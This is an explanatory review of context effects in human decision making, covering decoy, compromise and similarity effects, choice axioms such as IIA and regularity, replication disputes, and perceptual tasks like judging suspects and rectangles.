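# Context effects in human and machine choice: judging what is true and choosing what is better

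## What is a context effect, and how do questions of fact differ from questions of value?

A context effect is a change in someone's choice between given options caused by the other options on offer or by the wording that describes them. For example, a shopper who would choose the lighter of two laptops may choose the one with the larger screen when a third laptop is added, even though the first two haven't changed. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied such changes for half a century. Amos Tversky set out the similarity hypothesis in 1972; Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto introduced the attraction effect in 1982; and Itamar Simonson introduced the compromise effect in 1989. Much of the evidence concerns consumer products, but *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, also lists reports on frogs, honey bees,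 cats and slime mould.

### Two problems with the same numbers

Suppose a cyclist is choosing among three bicycles, which a magazine has scored from 0 to 100 for lightness and for value for money. The first scores 40 and 60, the second 60 and 40, and the third 35 and 55. Now suppose a detective is considering three suspects, and two equally trustworthy witnesses have given evidence against each. Psychologists have given students problems like this in the laboratory. The strength of each witness's evidence is rated on the same scale, and the three suspects have the same pairs of numbers as the three bicycles. Someone who saw only the numbers could not tell which problem they came from.

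The detective can be wrong about a matter of fact, because who committed the crime does not depend on what the detective wants. Neither does the strength of the evidence, which supports the first two suspects equally and the third less. No such fact determines which of the first two bicycles is better for the cyclist, because that depends only on her aims. If she rides in the mountains, lightness may matter more to her than money, and then the second bicycle is better for her. She can still make a mistake by choosing the third bicycle, which is worse than the first in both weight and price and would suit hardly anyone.

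The detective faces an inference-based choice, in which he has to pick the option that best meets a factual criterion. The cyclist faces a value-based choice, also called a preferential choice. She picks what she prefers, and no answer is correct independently of her aims. *Comparing perceptual and preferential decision making* (Dutilh and Rieskamp, 2015) makes the same distinction between decisions that have an outside criterion of quality and decisions whose quality depends on the chooser's subjective goals. Perceptual tasks, such as pointing to the largest of three rectangles, are inference-based choices in which the chooser can see the evidence.

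Many researchers contrast "perceptual" with "value-based" choice. Smith and Krajbich (2021), in *Mental representations distinguish value-based decisions from perceptual decisions*, call this contrast ill-defined because it combines two distinctions: whether the criterion is objective or subjective, and whether the chooser evaluates the thing in view or something it represents. Someone shown a photograph of a cake could judge how much of the screen the picture fills or how many calories the cake contains. Both questions have correct answers, but only the second is about something the picture represents. The detective's problem resembles the calorie question because he reasons from numbers to an event he did not see. An experiment with rectangles may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge suspects, even though both tasks concern matters of fact.

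Choices among gambles fall between questions of fact and questions of value. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, discuss a 29 percent chance of $3, a 5 percent chance of $17.50 and a 9 percent chance of $9.70. Each has an expected value (the prize multiplied by its probability) of about 87 cents. Arithmetic can determine which gamble pays best over thousands of plays, but which one a person should want for a single play depends on her taste for risk. An experimenter who marks the higher expected value as the right answer has therefore chosen her goal for her.

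### Target, competitor and decoy

Each option can be plotted as a point, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical axis. The option at (40, 60) is the target, and the option at (60, 40) is the competitor. Neither is better on both scores. The experimenter adds a third option, the decoy, to favour the target, and its position determines which effect she is testing for.

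A decoy at (35, 55) is worse than the target on both scores but better than the competitor on the second. If adding the decoy raises the target's share of choices, this is called an attraction effect. Researchers also call it the asymmetric dominance effect, because only the target dominates the decoy. If adding the decoy lowers the target's share relative to the competitor's, this is called a repulsion effect.

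Moving the third option to (20, 80) makes it very strong on one score and very weak on the other, which puts the target in the middle. If the target gains share because of that position, the result is a compromise effect. Moving the third option to (62, 38) instead makes it nearly identical to the competitor. These two similar options are expected to split their supporters, leaving the dissimilar target ahead, which is called the similarity effect.

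These positions do not determine what people will choose. An option at (62, 38) resembles the competitor, which should reduce the competitor's share, but it also makes the competitor the middle option, which should increase that share. The dominated decoy at (35, 55) is close to the target, so by the similarity effect it should take share from the target. In *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues show that in such cases the definitions require opposite changes in the same ratio, so both effects cannot occur at once. They therefore ask researchers to state whether they predict an effect in a given arrangement or claim only that it can occur.

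Experimenters often measure a context effect with the relative choice share of the target, which is the number of target choices divided by the total number of target and competitor choices, excluding choices of the decoy. In a balanced design, the decoy favours one option on half the trials and its rival on the other half, so a consistent preference for one option cancels out and a share of one half means no context effect.

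A framing effect is a change in choice caused by how the options are described, while the set of options stays the same. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of every 100 die. The outcomes are identical, so if the patient's decision differs, the description caused the change. Spektor and colleagues use the term "context effect" only for effects of changing the make-up of the choice set, which excludes framing. The broader usage covers both kinds of effect, because in both the choice changes while the options being compared do not.

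### What a chooser without context effects would look like

People also change their minds for no visible reason. In an experiment by the economist John Hey, described by Rieskamp and colleagues, 53 participants made the same hundred choices between pairs of gambles in each of five sessions. On average they reversed 11 percent of their choices between the first session and the second, and none repeated every choice. A single reversal is therefore not evidence of a context effect. Theories of context must explain systematic shifts in the probability of choosing an option.

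The standard starting point is a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in the 1950s. Each option *a* has a fixed positive strength *v(a)*, and the probability of choosing it from a set *S* is its strength divided by the total strength in the set:

P(*a* from *S*) = *v(a)* / (sum of *v(b)* over every option *b* in *S*)

Suppose the target and the competitor each have strength 10 and the decoy has strength 1. When only the target and competitor are available, each is chosen half the time. Adding the decoy raises the total strength to 21, so the target and competitor are each chosen 10/21 of the time and the decoy 1/21. The decoy takes share from the other two in proportion to their strengths, so the ratio of target to competitor choices is still 1.

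Economists usually call this constant ratio the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, meaning that the odds of one option against another do not depend on what else is available. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) relates IIA to Luce's own starting assumption, the choice axiom. The axiom treats a choice from a large set as if it had two steps. The probability of choosing *a* equals the probability of choosing something from a smaller group that contains *a*, times the probability of choosing *a* from that group alone. In the example, the chance of choosing either the target or the competitor is 20/21, the chance of choosing the target from that pair is 1/2, and the product is 10/21. The axiom is equivalent to constant odds, and it is also equivalent to Luce's rule if every option in every pair has some chance of being chosen.

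The name IIA has several meanings. Rieskamp and colleagues use it for a weaker condition, which requires only that the order of two options stay the same when each is compared with a different third option. Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the name and use "constant ratio rule" instead.

Regularity is a looser requirement than constant odds. It requires that adding an option never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. Regularity follows from the choice axiom, because the probability of choosing *a* from the larger set is its probability in the smaller set multiplied by a number no greater than one. It also follows from the random utility model, in which the worth of each option fluctuates from moment to moment, the pattern of fluctuation is the same whatever the set, and the chooser takes whichever option is worth the most at the time. If an option is worth the most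 of three at some moment, it is also worth more than either of the others alone, so adding a third option to a pair can't make either of the original two more likely to be chosen.

Under simple scalability, each option has one fixed score, as in Luce's rule, and its share rises with that score and falls with the scores of its rivals. The function relating scores to shares can differ from Luce's, so his rule is a special case. IIA therefore implies both regularity and simple scalability, at least where all probabilities are positive. Regularity and simple scalability do not imply each other, and neither implies IIA.

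To illustrate the differences, suppose A wins 55 percent of choices against B, and we then add a third option.

| Situation | A | B | Third option | A's share of A and B choices | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alone | 55% | 45% | none | 55% | |
| Luce's rule holds | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% | 55% | none |
| Both fall, B by more | 52% | 38% | 10% | 58% | IIA |
| A rises | 60% | 37% | 3% | 62% | IIA, regularity |
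| Both fall and B overtakes A | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% | IIA, simple scalability |

When A falls from 55 to 52 percent and B from 45 to 38, the odds shift in A's favour, so IIA fails. Regularity holds because neither option's share rose. If A instead rises to 60 percent, regularity fails too, and no random utility model can produce the figures. Simple scalability can still hold in that case because A leads B both before and after. It fails in the last row, where A beats B in the pair, and so must have the higher score, but trails B in the larger set. Gérard Debreu, an economist, described a similar case in 1960. A music lover chooses a recording of a Beethoven symphony more often than one of a Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the same symphony is added, the choices for Beethoven are divided between the two recordings, and the Debussy is chosen more often than either. Transport economists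 call this the red bus/blue bus problem.

Simple scalability can fail even when people choose between only two options at a time. Rieskamp and colleagues report data on the three 87-cent gambles in which people chose the $3 gamble over the $17.50 one 59 percent of the time, and the $17.50 gamble over the $9.70 one 72 percent of the time. If each gamble had a fixed score, people should have chosen the $3 gamble over the $9.70 one at least 72 percent of the time, but they did so 51 percent of the time.

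What an experiment can rule out therefore depends on which sets it compares. Many recent studies never show the target and competitor alone. They compare two sets that each add a decoy, one near the target and the other near the competitor. Suppose that the target is chosen more often, and the competitor less often, when the decoy is near the target. Under simple scalability, the target's gain implies that this decoy is weaker than the other one, while the competitor's loss implies that it is stronger. Both cannot be true, so the result refutes fixed scores. However, Davis-Stober and colleagues prove that the result is compatible with regularity, which only a comparison between a set and a larger set containing it can test directly.

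Pooled data can violate IIA even when nobody changes their mind about how the original options compare. Suppose 50 car buyers care about comfort and buy a luxurious car, while another 50 care about price and buy a cheap one. If a second cheap car then attracts half of the price-conscious buyers, the ratio of luxurious to original cheap cars chosen changes from 50:50 to 50:25. Pooling cannot produce a violation of regularity in this way. If adding an option never raises any buyer's probability of choosing the luxurious car, it cannot raise the average probability, so a rise in the pooled figures means that at least some buyers responded to the context.

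### Consistent choices and good choices

Calling a chooser reliable can mean that she is consistent, so her choice between two options does not depend on which other options are available or how the two are described. It can also mean that she chooses well, which means being accurate on a question of fact and succeeding by her own standard on a question of value. IIA, regularity and simple scalability are all tests of consistency.

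A detective who reads only the first witness's statements is consistent. He always prefers a suspect who scores 60 on them to one who scores 40, whoever the other suspects are, but he ignores half the evidence. His colleague weighs both witnesses but leans towards whichever of the two leading suspects has a weaker lookalike. She can be manipulated, but this doesn't make her less accurate when the evidence against the two is equal, as it is at (40, 60) and (60, 40). It does when the evidence favours one suspect and the lookalike pulls her towards the other. Experimenters who make the target and competitor equally strong, so that they can detect a small context effect, are therefore studying it where it does the least harm.

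The same holds for the cyclist. If she always buys the cheapest bicycle and always regrets it on the first hill, no decoy will change her choice, but she will keep choosing badly. The shop's line-up may sway another buyer between two bicycles he would like equally, and he will be no worse off.

An observer can seldom check more than consistency in value-based choices. Rieskamp and colleagues note that nobody can judge whether a preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream is rational without knowing the person's goals and beliefs, so most theorists rely on coherence among choices instead. Experimenters use consistency in scoring, too. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus*, a 2026 brain-stimulation study that gave people perceptual and value-based versions of one task, reports the results under the joint heading of "accuracy/consistency". Critics such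 as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer object that coherence is an inadequate standard. They doubt that choices should be called irrational for breaking a consistency rule if they help a person reach her goals.

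## How reliably do decoys change choices about value?

Three papers established the effects that later researchers have argued over. In 1972 Tversky asked people to choose between pairs of options, including gambles, and then from sets of three. The added option drew choices mainly from the one it resembled, which violates Luce's rule but not regularity. As late as 1977, Luce remarked that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no experiment had contradicted.

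Huber, Payne and Puto contradicted it in 1982. They too compared pairs with sets of three, using consumer products and gambles described by numbers, but the target dominated their third option. Hardly anyone should want such an option, yet adding it to the pair raised the target's share. In the most famous later demonstration, described in *Predictably Irrational* (2008), the behavioural economist Dan Ariely offered a business-school class a cheap web subscription to a magazine and a more expensive one that included the print edition. When these were the only options, 32 percent chose the combined subscription. When he added a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one, 84 percent chose the combined subscription.

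Simonson, who described the compromise effect in 1989, thought that people who are unsure what they want look for reasons to choose one option over another. He found the attraction effect stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others.

### The dispute of 2014

For three decades, most researchers treated the attraction effect as large and general. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that it depended on describing every product by a pair of numbers, which shops rarely do. They ran 19 studies in which people could judge at least one feature without a number, for example by sight or taste. In one, participants sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and some also sampled a decoy, grape mixed at half strength. The decoy should have made the normal grape more appealing, but the normal grape's share fell from 53 to 39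 percent, a drop just short of statistical significance. The decoy did not significantly help its target in any of the 19 studies, and in one, on bottled water, it significantly hurt the target.

They then kept the options fixed and changed only how people saw them. In one study, 507 people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516, with or without a decoy that offered a 23 percent chance of $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14 to 28 percent. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24 to 26 percent. In a second study with different gambles and 791 people, the share rose from 21 to 37 percent with numbers and from 34 to 35 percent with wheels. With televisions, a decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 percent when a rating described the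 picture quality, but not when participants saw a sharp or blurred picture.

Frederick and colleagues counted 38 studies. The attraction effect appeared in four of the five tests that used only numbers, in two of five that added a picture or verbal description, and in none of 27 others. Those 27 included attempts to replicate the five published demonstrations the researchers knew of that had used more realistic options.

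Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar result. They made 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 73 different sets of options from 23 product classes, and found it reliably in 11. If each test had the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, chance alone would produce four or five. Eleven is more than that, but significantly fewer than studies of that size should have found if the effect were as dependable as its reputation suggests. The effect was weaker when options were presented with pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions.

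Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research* with *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*, arguing that the effect needs certain conditions. The chooser has to be nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor, since someone who dislikes grape will not choose a grape drink just because a worse one is available. She also has to notice that the target dominates the decoy, because otherwise the decoy is just a third option.

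The reply explains some of the failures well. A group that splits 53 to 47 between grape and cherry may consist mostly of people who firmly prefer one or the other, with few who are indifferent. Some decoys were also not strictly dominated. For example, the decoy for a better-known brand of orange juice was a supermarket's own juice that cost 20 cents less, and 13 percent of participants chose it.

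The reply explains the gamble results less well. Almost nobody chose the dominated gamble in either format, so people evidently noticed that it was worse. When Frederick and colleagues asked another group to estimate the chances from the wheels, the average answers were 71 and 28 percent; the true values were 73 and 28. There is also no sign that the wheel groups were further from indifference, since without a decoy they split more evenly between the two gambles than the groups who saw numbers. Something about the numbers themselves seems to have helped the decoy work.

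### Pictures of amounts and pictures of kinds

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, proposed that a decoy's effect depends on whether people can perceive a feature as an amount. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they cannot see green as twice red. In the first experiment, about 1,500 people in Britain imagined buying olive oil and saw photographs of a big, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one, both full. Some also saw a third bottle between them, the same size and price as one of the full bottles but with less oil in it.

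With only the two full bottles on offer, 42.5 percent chose the big one. Adding a partly filled big bottle raised that to 69.9 percent, and adding a partly filled small bottle raised the small bottle's share from 57.5 to 80.1 percent. These figures leave out 24 people who chose a decoy, but even counting them, and assuming all 24 had faced the same decoy, its target's share would still have risen by well over 15 points. Regularity therefore fails in this experiment, which showed the options as pictures without numbers. The effect persisted when the researchers added price tags and when they placed the competitor between the target and the decoy.

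In experiments with 6,005 adults, the attraction effect became a repulsion effect when the pictures showed kinds, such as colours, rather than amounts. That fits the 2014 failures with jelly beans, fruit and popcorn flavours, but not the wheels, which show an amount and still gave no effect. Brendl and colleagues allow for such exceptions because they think visible amounts promote the attraction effect but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

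### The registered report of 2025

Many earlier studies were small and used different products, displays and participants. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the display in one large experiment. In a registered report, a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect data, so it cannot reject the paper for disappointing results.

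The researchers recruited 2,293 participants online, all in the United States. Each made 12 choices among consumer goods: six with the features in a table of numbers, and the same six with the features as bar graphs. Half of the participants saw each option in its own row, and the other half saw each in its own column. For the 1,996 people who saw three options, the researchers also used all six orders of target, competitor and decoy. The two formats, two layouts and six orders made 24 conditions. The other 297 people saw only the target and competitor.

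The main measure was the relative choice share of the target, for which one half means no effect.

| What varied | Version | Target's relative share |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Numbers | 62.3% |
| | Bar graphs | 58.2% |
| Layout | Options in rows | 60.3% |
| | Options in columns | 60.2% |
| Order | Decoy, target, competitor | 66.1% |
| | Competitor, target, decoy | 61.2% |
| | Target, decoy, competitor | 60.9% |
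| | Competitor, decoy, target | 60.0% |
| | Decoy, competitor, target | 57.2% |
| | Target, competitor, decoy | 56.1% |

Overall, people chose the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor. The target's share of these choices was significantly above one half in 23 of the 24 conditions after correction for the number of tests. In the remaining condition it was 54.4 percent, which missed the corrected threshold. The effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, perhaps because people compare adjacent options more readily.

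The size of the effect also depended on the products. Hasan and colleagues took paper towels, highlighters and walking shoes from an earlier experiment by Takao Noguchi and Neil Stewart, in which the target's relative share had been 82, 80 and 64 percent. They added apartments, laptops and cars with new values. A copying error changed one of the shoe decoys, so they left shoes out when comparing old products with new. The target's share was now 66 percent for highlighters and paper towels shown as numbers, and 59 percent for the new products. For the new products alone, the share exceeded one half in all 24 conditions, but the effect was significant in only 11. The researchers had picked the old products because they had produced the effect before, and effects picked for their size usually shrink when the experiment is repeated. An exploratory analysis suggested that numbers produced a larger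 effect than bars only for the old products.

This is the best evidence so far that decoys shift purchases of products described by two stated features. Much of the 2014 critique still applies, because choosers can read the exact amount of each feature from a bar graph. Hasan and colleagues did not test tastes, photographs or familiar brands, and they acknowledge that people may handle such options differently. They also cite a 2021 study by Trendl, Stewart and Mullett in which decoys had no effect when people chose among films by title.

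### Rows and columns

The finding on layout was surprising because earlier studies, according to the review by Spektor and colleagues, had found that swapping a table's rows and columns changes the context effects. When each option had its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, the similarity effect took its normal direction, the compromise effect reversed and the attraction effect nearly vanished. The usual explanation is that rows make it easy to compare options on one feature at a time, while columns encourage people to judge each option as a whole.

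Hasan and colleagues found a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The contrast that Cataldo and Cohen had reported with bar graphs in 2019 did not appear even when only bar graphs were analysed. One possible reason is that people who face a long series of similar choices may develop shortcuts that depend on what is easy to do with the table, and 12 choices leave little time for that. Layout did change how much order mattered. With bar graphs, the target's share in the most favourable order was 66.6 percent in rows and 59.9 percent in columns. The experiment included no compromise or similarity decoys, so it did not test whether transposing a table reverses those two effects.

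### Relative and absolute shares

The relative share leaves out everyone who chose the decoy, so it can rise even when the target loses customers, as long as the competitor loses a larger proportion of its own. This happened in Frederick and colleagues' web survey of about 4,000 people about televisions. Among those who saw numbers, the decoy reduced the target's share of all choices from 29 to 28 percent and the competitor's from 71 to 56, while 16 percent chose the decoy. The target's relative share therefore rose from 29 to 33 percent. The researchers counted this as one of their four successes with numbers, but only after subtracting an estimate of how many people had clicked at random.

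A shift like that violates IIA but not regularity, because neither television's share of all choices rose. Testing regularity therefore requires each option's share of all choices, including choices of the decoy.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three context effects had a robust influence on relative shares, but that the attraction and compromise effects had only a weak influence on absolute shares. An older meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee (1995), *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found a similar gap. Decoys violated IIA whether the target was the higher-quality or the lower-quality brand, but they violated regularity only when it was the higher-quality brand. This pattern may not be general, because in the paper's own experiment one group of participants showed it and another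 showed the reverse.

Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, show that researchers can test regularity indirectly without a two-option baseline if they use one three-option set with a decoy for option A and another with a decoy for option B. If people chose between A and B alone, the probabilities of choosing each would add up to 1. Under regularity, adding A's decoy to that pair cannot raise the probability of choosing A, and the same goes for B and its decoy. The two target probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so an average absolute target share above 50 percent violates regularity.

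The registered report passes that mark. Its 1,996 participants with three options made 23,952 choices, and 22,524 of them entered the analysis of target against competitor, which leaves about 6 percent for the decoys. The target took 60 percent of the analyzed choices, or about 57 percent of all choices. When Katsimpokis and colleagues applied the same test to four earlier studies, the attraction effect remained in both studies of consumer products, though it was smaller than the relative share had suggested. It disappeared in one of the other two, which asked people to find the largest rectangle.

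### A fault in the usual measure

Katsimpokis and colleagues also found a mistake in how researchers often calculate the relative share. Suppose someone chooses the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times in the first set, then chooses the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in the second set, where the two options swap roles. The target's share is 60 percent in the first set and 40 percent in the second. The average is 50 percent, so there is no context effect. Many researchers add up the counts first, which gives 40 target choices out of 75, or 53 percent, and wrongly suggests a small effect. Adding the counts gives the first set more weight because it contributed 50 choices and the second only 25. In other cases, the same error can hide a real effect.

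This fault in the measure matters little for the attraction effect, because few people choose a dominated decoy and the two totals stay close. Compromise and similarity decoys are good options, so the number of people who choose them may differ greatly between the two sets. In a reanalysis of five published studies, the faulty and corrected measures disagreed in 4 of 15 cases, all involving compromise or similarity effects. With the corrected measure, none of the three studies on consumer choice showed a clear similarity effect.

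One of those three was the 2019 experiment by Cataldo and Cohen, and the reanalysis used the half that presented options in columns. With pooled counts, that half showed a similarity effect and a slightly reversed compromise effect, consistent with the layout findings. With the corrected measure, the estimates for both effects were compatible with no effect. Cataldo and Cohen had used a regression rather than either measure, so this does not refute their analysis, but it gives a second reason to doubt that columns reverse context effects.

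### Choices after experience

Many theorists assume that decoys work because people form their preferences while looking at the options. If so, someone who already knows what she likes should be hard to sway, and decoys would matter mainly for unfamiliar purchases. Liu and Trueblood (2023), in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, tested this with people who do small paid tasks online. Participants chose between jobs counting circles or squares on a screen. One set offered four screens of 12 shapes, three of 16 or two of 24, each totaling 48 shapes. In some blocks participants had to do the job they chose, and in others they only chose.

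Doing the work changed which job people preferred. In the first experiment, which 199 people completed, those who at first chose without doing the jobs split evenly between a longer, easier job and a shorter, harder one. Once they had to do the jobs, about two thirds chose the shorter one. People who did the jobs first kept that preference when they no longer had to do them.

The context effects persisted with experience, but they were reversed. Among people doing the jobs they chose, 56 percent picked the shorter job when it was the shortest of the three, but only 21 percent did when an even shorter job made it the middle option. Similar reversals appeared in a second experiment with 197 people, even though it showed the options in rows, the layout previously associated with normal compromise effects. Liu and Trueblood conclude that people keep comparing options with one another even after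 learning what they like.

The compromise result supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because a mixture of two kinds of people would produce much the same reversal without anyone responding to context. Someone who always wants the fewest screens will take the shorter job in one set and the still shorter one in the other. With the sets reversed, someone who always wants the fewest shapes per screen will take the job with fewer shapes per screen in one and the job with still fewer in the other.

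Dominated decoys make a better test because nobody has a good reason to want them. With these decoys, the reversal was small. In the group that did the jobs from the start, 58 percent chose the shorter job when the decoy was an inferior version of it, and 65 percent chose it when the decoy was an inferior version of the other job. But 9 percent chose the decoy in the first case, and the gap disappears if those people wanted the shorter job and picked the wrong version.

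Response times are stronger evidence that context still mattered. With dominated decoys, participants in both experiments favoured the competitor in their fastest answers but showed the normal attraction effect, favouring the target, in slower ones. Fixed tastes and a few misplaced clicks would not easily produce this reversal. However, the researchers sorted answers by speed across the whole group, so part of the reversal may reflect differences between fast and slow participants.

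## Do decoys also change judgements of fact?

In all of these studies people chose what they wanted. Someone without firm views on highlighters may well take guidance from the other highlighters on the page. Someone judging a fact has less reason to do so, because the evidence against one suspect does not get stronger when a weaker suspect is added to the list. Tversky's 1972 paper included a perceptual task, using squares that contained dots, and found little effect. Three of eight participants showed the similarity effect in this task, compared with six of eight when they chose among scholarship candidates and all eight when they chose among gambles.

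### Three suspects

In 2012 Jennifer Trueblood published three experiments based on the detective's problem. Students at Indiana University saw a table of three suspects, each with two testimony ratings, and picked the one most likely to have committed the crime. Trueblood told them that the two testimonies were equally valid and important, so the suspect with the highest total was the best answer. Each student judged 240 sets of suspects. One suspect clearly stood out in half of the sets, and Trueblood excluded 6 of the 150 students for poor accuracy on those sets.

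The first experiment tested the attraction effect with three kinds of decoy. If the target scores 40 and 60, a range decoy might score 35 and 60, which is worse only on the target's lower score. A frequency decoy might score 40 and 55, worse only on the target's higher score, and a range-frequency decoy might score 35 and 55, worse on both. Students chose the target 56 percent of the time and the competitor 39 percent with range decoys, compared with 52 and 39 percent with frequency decoys, and 52 and 41 percent with range-frequency decoys. All three gaps were statistically significant. The range decoy had also worked best when Huber, Payne and Puto tested consumer goods thirty years earlier.

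In the second experiment, the third suspect closely resembled the competitor but had slightly more lopsided scores. Students chose the dissimilar suspect, the target, 51 percent of the time and the competitor 30 percent, which leaves 19 percent for the lookalike. Some of the gap between the target and the competitor could arise even if students did not respond to context. A student who ignored the instructions and trusted only the first witness would always pick the suspect with the highest first score. Depending on the lookalike's scores, that would be either the lookalike or the target, but never the competitor.

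Students who always pick an extreme would work against a compromise effect, but there was still one in the third experiment. Trueblood ordered five suspects by the balance of evidence against them, from lopsided one way to lopsided the other, and showed students three adjacent suspects at a time. Students chose the middle suspect 48 percent of the time and its main rival, at one end of the set, 38 percent. In three of the four possible comparisons, they chose the same suspect significantly more often in the middle of a set than at the end.

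Trueblood compared only sets of three, so her attraction result rules out fixed scores for guilt but does not test regularity directly. The averages also do not show whether both decoys worked or only one. Under the indirect test, regularity allows an average target share of at most 50 percent, and the observed share was 56 percent. But Trueblood compared the target's share with the competitor's, not with 50 percent, so the figure suggests a violation but does not establish one.

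The shifts made the students only slightly less accurate, because the leading suspects were nearly tied. One of these suspects, for example, averaged 35 from one witness and 65 from the other. Trueblood varied each score around its assigned value, with a variance of 1, to keep the task from becoming monotonous. If two suspects have the same assigned total, their actual totals, each about 100, differ by less than 2 points in about two sets out of three. A student who leaned towards the target therefore chose a suspect with at most a point or two less evidence against them.

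Averages can also hide how much people differ. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes a study in which Liew, Howe and Little gave participants the same kind of suspects problem and grouped those who chose alike. The strength of the attraction effect varied greatly from person to person.

### Three rectangles

Because a table of testimony ratings looks much like a table of prices and quality ratings, students may have judged it the way they choose products. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, used rectangles instead of numerical ratings. Participants saw three black rectangles in a row and pressed a key to choose the one with the largest area. Height and width replaced the two testimonies. The target and competitor always had equal areas, but one was wider and the other taller. The decoy was a smaller rectangle.

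With range decoys, participants chose one of the two large rectangles 56 percent of the time when it was the target and 45 percent when it was the competitor. They chose the other 51 and 41 percent of the time, respectively. The range-frequency decoy had a weaker but still significant effect, and the frequency decoy had no significant effect. Of the 49 participants, 69 percent leaned towards the target with range decoys, 61 percent with range-frequency decoys and 59 percent with frequency decoys. If decoys had no effect, about half would lean towards the target by chance.

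Two further experiments tested the other effects. The similarity effect was significant, and 69 percent of participants showed it. The compromise effect just missed significance (p = .054), though 66 percent showed it. The researchers argue that a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, would have been justified and made the result significant. But they had not shown in advance that they would use one, and a gap of two percentage points is small whichever test is used.

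| Effect | Suspects: target | Suspects: competitor | Rectangles: target | Rectangles: competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction, average of three decoys | 53% | 40% | 51% | 46% |
| Similarity | 51% | 30% | 37% | 32% |
| Compromise | 48% | 38% | 42% | 40% |

All the effects go in the same direction in both tasks, but they are much smaller with rectangles. For the similarity effect, the dissimilar option would get half of all choices if people treated the two similar options as one and then split their choices between them, and a third if they treated all three options as separate and equally good. The dissimilar suspect got 51 percent and the dissimilar rectangle got 37 percent. Trueblood and colleagues suggest that context effects may shrink when people answer quickly, as they do with shapes.

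An effect this small can easily fail to replicate. The failed replications by Frederick and colleagues in 2014 included the rectangle task, which Hasan and colleagues note was given to people at a picnic. The attraction effect also disappeared when Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed rectangle data. Other factual tasks provide some support. In 2005, Choplin and Hummel found an attraction effect when people judged the similarity of ovals, and in 2007, Maylor and Roberts found attraction and similarity effects in a test of memory for events.

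### Triangles and sequences

The effect can also reverse. *When the Good Looks Bad* (Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling, 2018) reports four preregistered perceptual studies with 301 participants. When the shapes formed a triangle instead of a row, the decoy lowered its target's share. The researchers were testing the tainting hypothesis, which holds that a bad option makes similar options look worse. For example, a disappointing tall rectangle would count against tall rectangles in general. They concluded that the outcome depended on both the arrangement on the screen and the design of the shapes.

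Evans, Holmes and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, showed 50 students the rectangles one at a time, for a second each, in varying order. The target and competitor again had equal areas. In a second experiment, with 50 more students, they used a neutral decoy that was as narrow as the tall rectangle and as low as the wide one, so it was equally inferior to both. There was then no real target, but the researchers kept the labels from the first experiment for comparison. They also reanalysed a 2015 experiment in which 55 students had seen three rectangles side by side. The table gives the target's relative share for each order, which is the order in time for the sequences and left to right for the 2015 experiment.

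| Order | In sequence | In sequence, neutral decoy | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor, decoy, target | 62% | 64% | 52% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Decoy, target, competitor | 56% | 49% | 66% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 48% | 51% | 37% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 41% | 41% | 43% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 40% | 39% | 62% |
| All orders | 51% | 51% | 53% |

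Evans and colleagues describe the high figures as attraction effects and the low ones as repulsion effects, which overstates the decoy's role in the sequences. The neutral decoy, which favoured neither rectangle, produced almost the same pattern. Whenever one of the two large rectangles came first, students tended to choose the other one. The researchers' explanation is that people forget what they saw first, so comparisons in its favour count for less by the time they answer. This is a kind of context effect, because the order affects which rectangle is chosen, but it has little to do with which rectangle the decoy resembles. The results differed much between the two experiments only when the decoy came first and the target second.

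The side-by-side results need a different explanation. Evans and colleagues found that the target did badly whenever the competitor stood between it and the decoy, and they suggest that people compare neighbours more readily. A simple preference for the middle rectangle would also explain much of this. The target took 59 and 66 percent when it was in the middle, and the competitor took nearly as much, 57 and 63 percent, when it was there. The decoy's own influence is clearer in the two orders where the decoy was in the middle and the target averaged 57 percent.

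The effect seems more robust for purchases, since the target stayed ahead in all six orders in the registered report by Hasan and colleagues.

### Worse than one rival, or worse than both?

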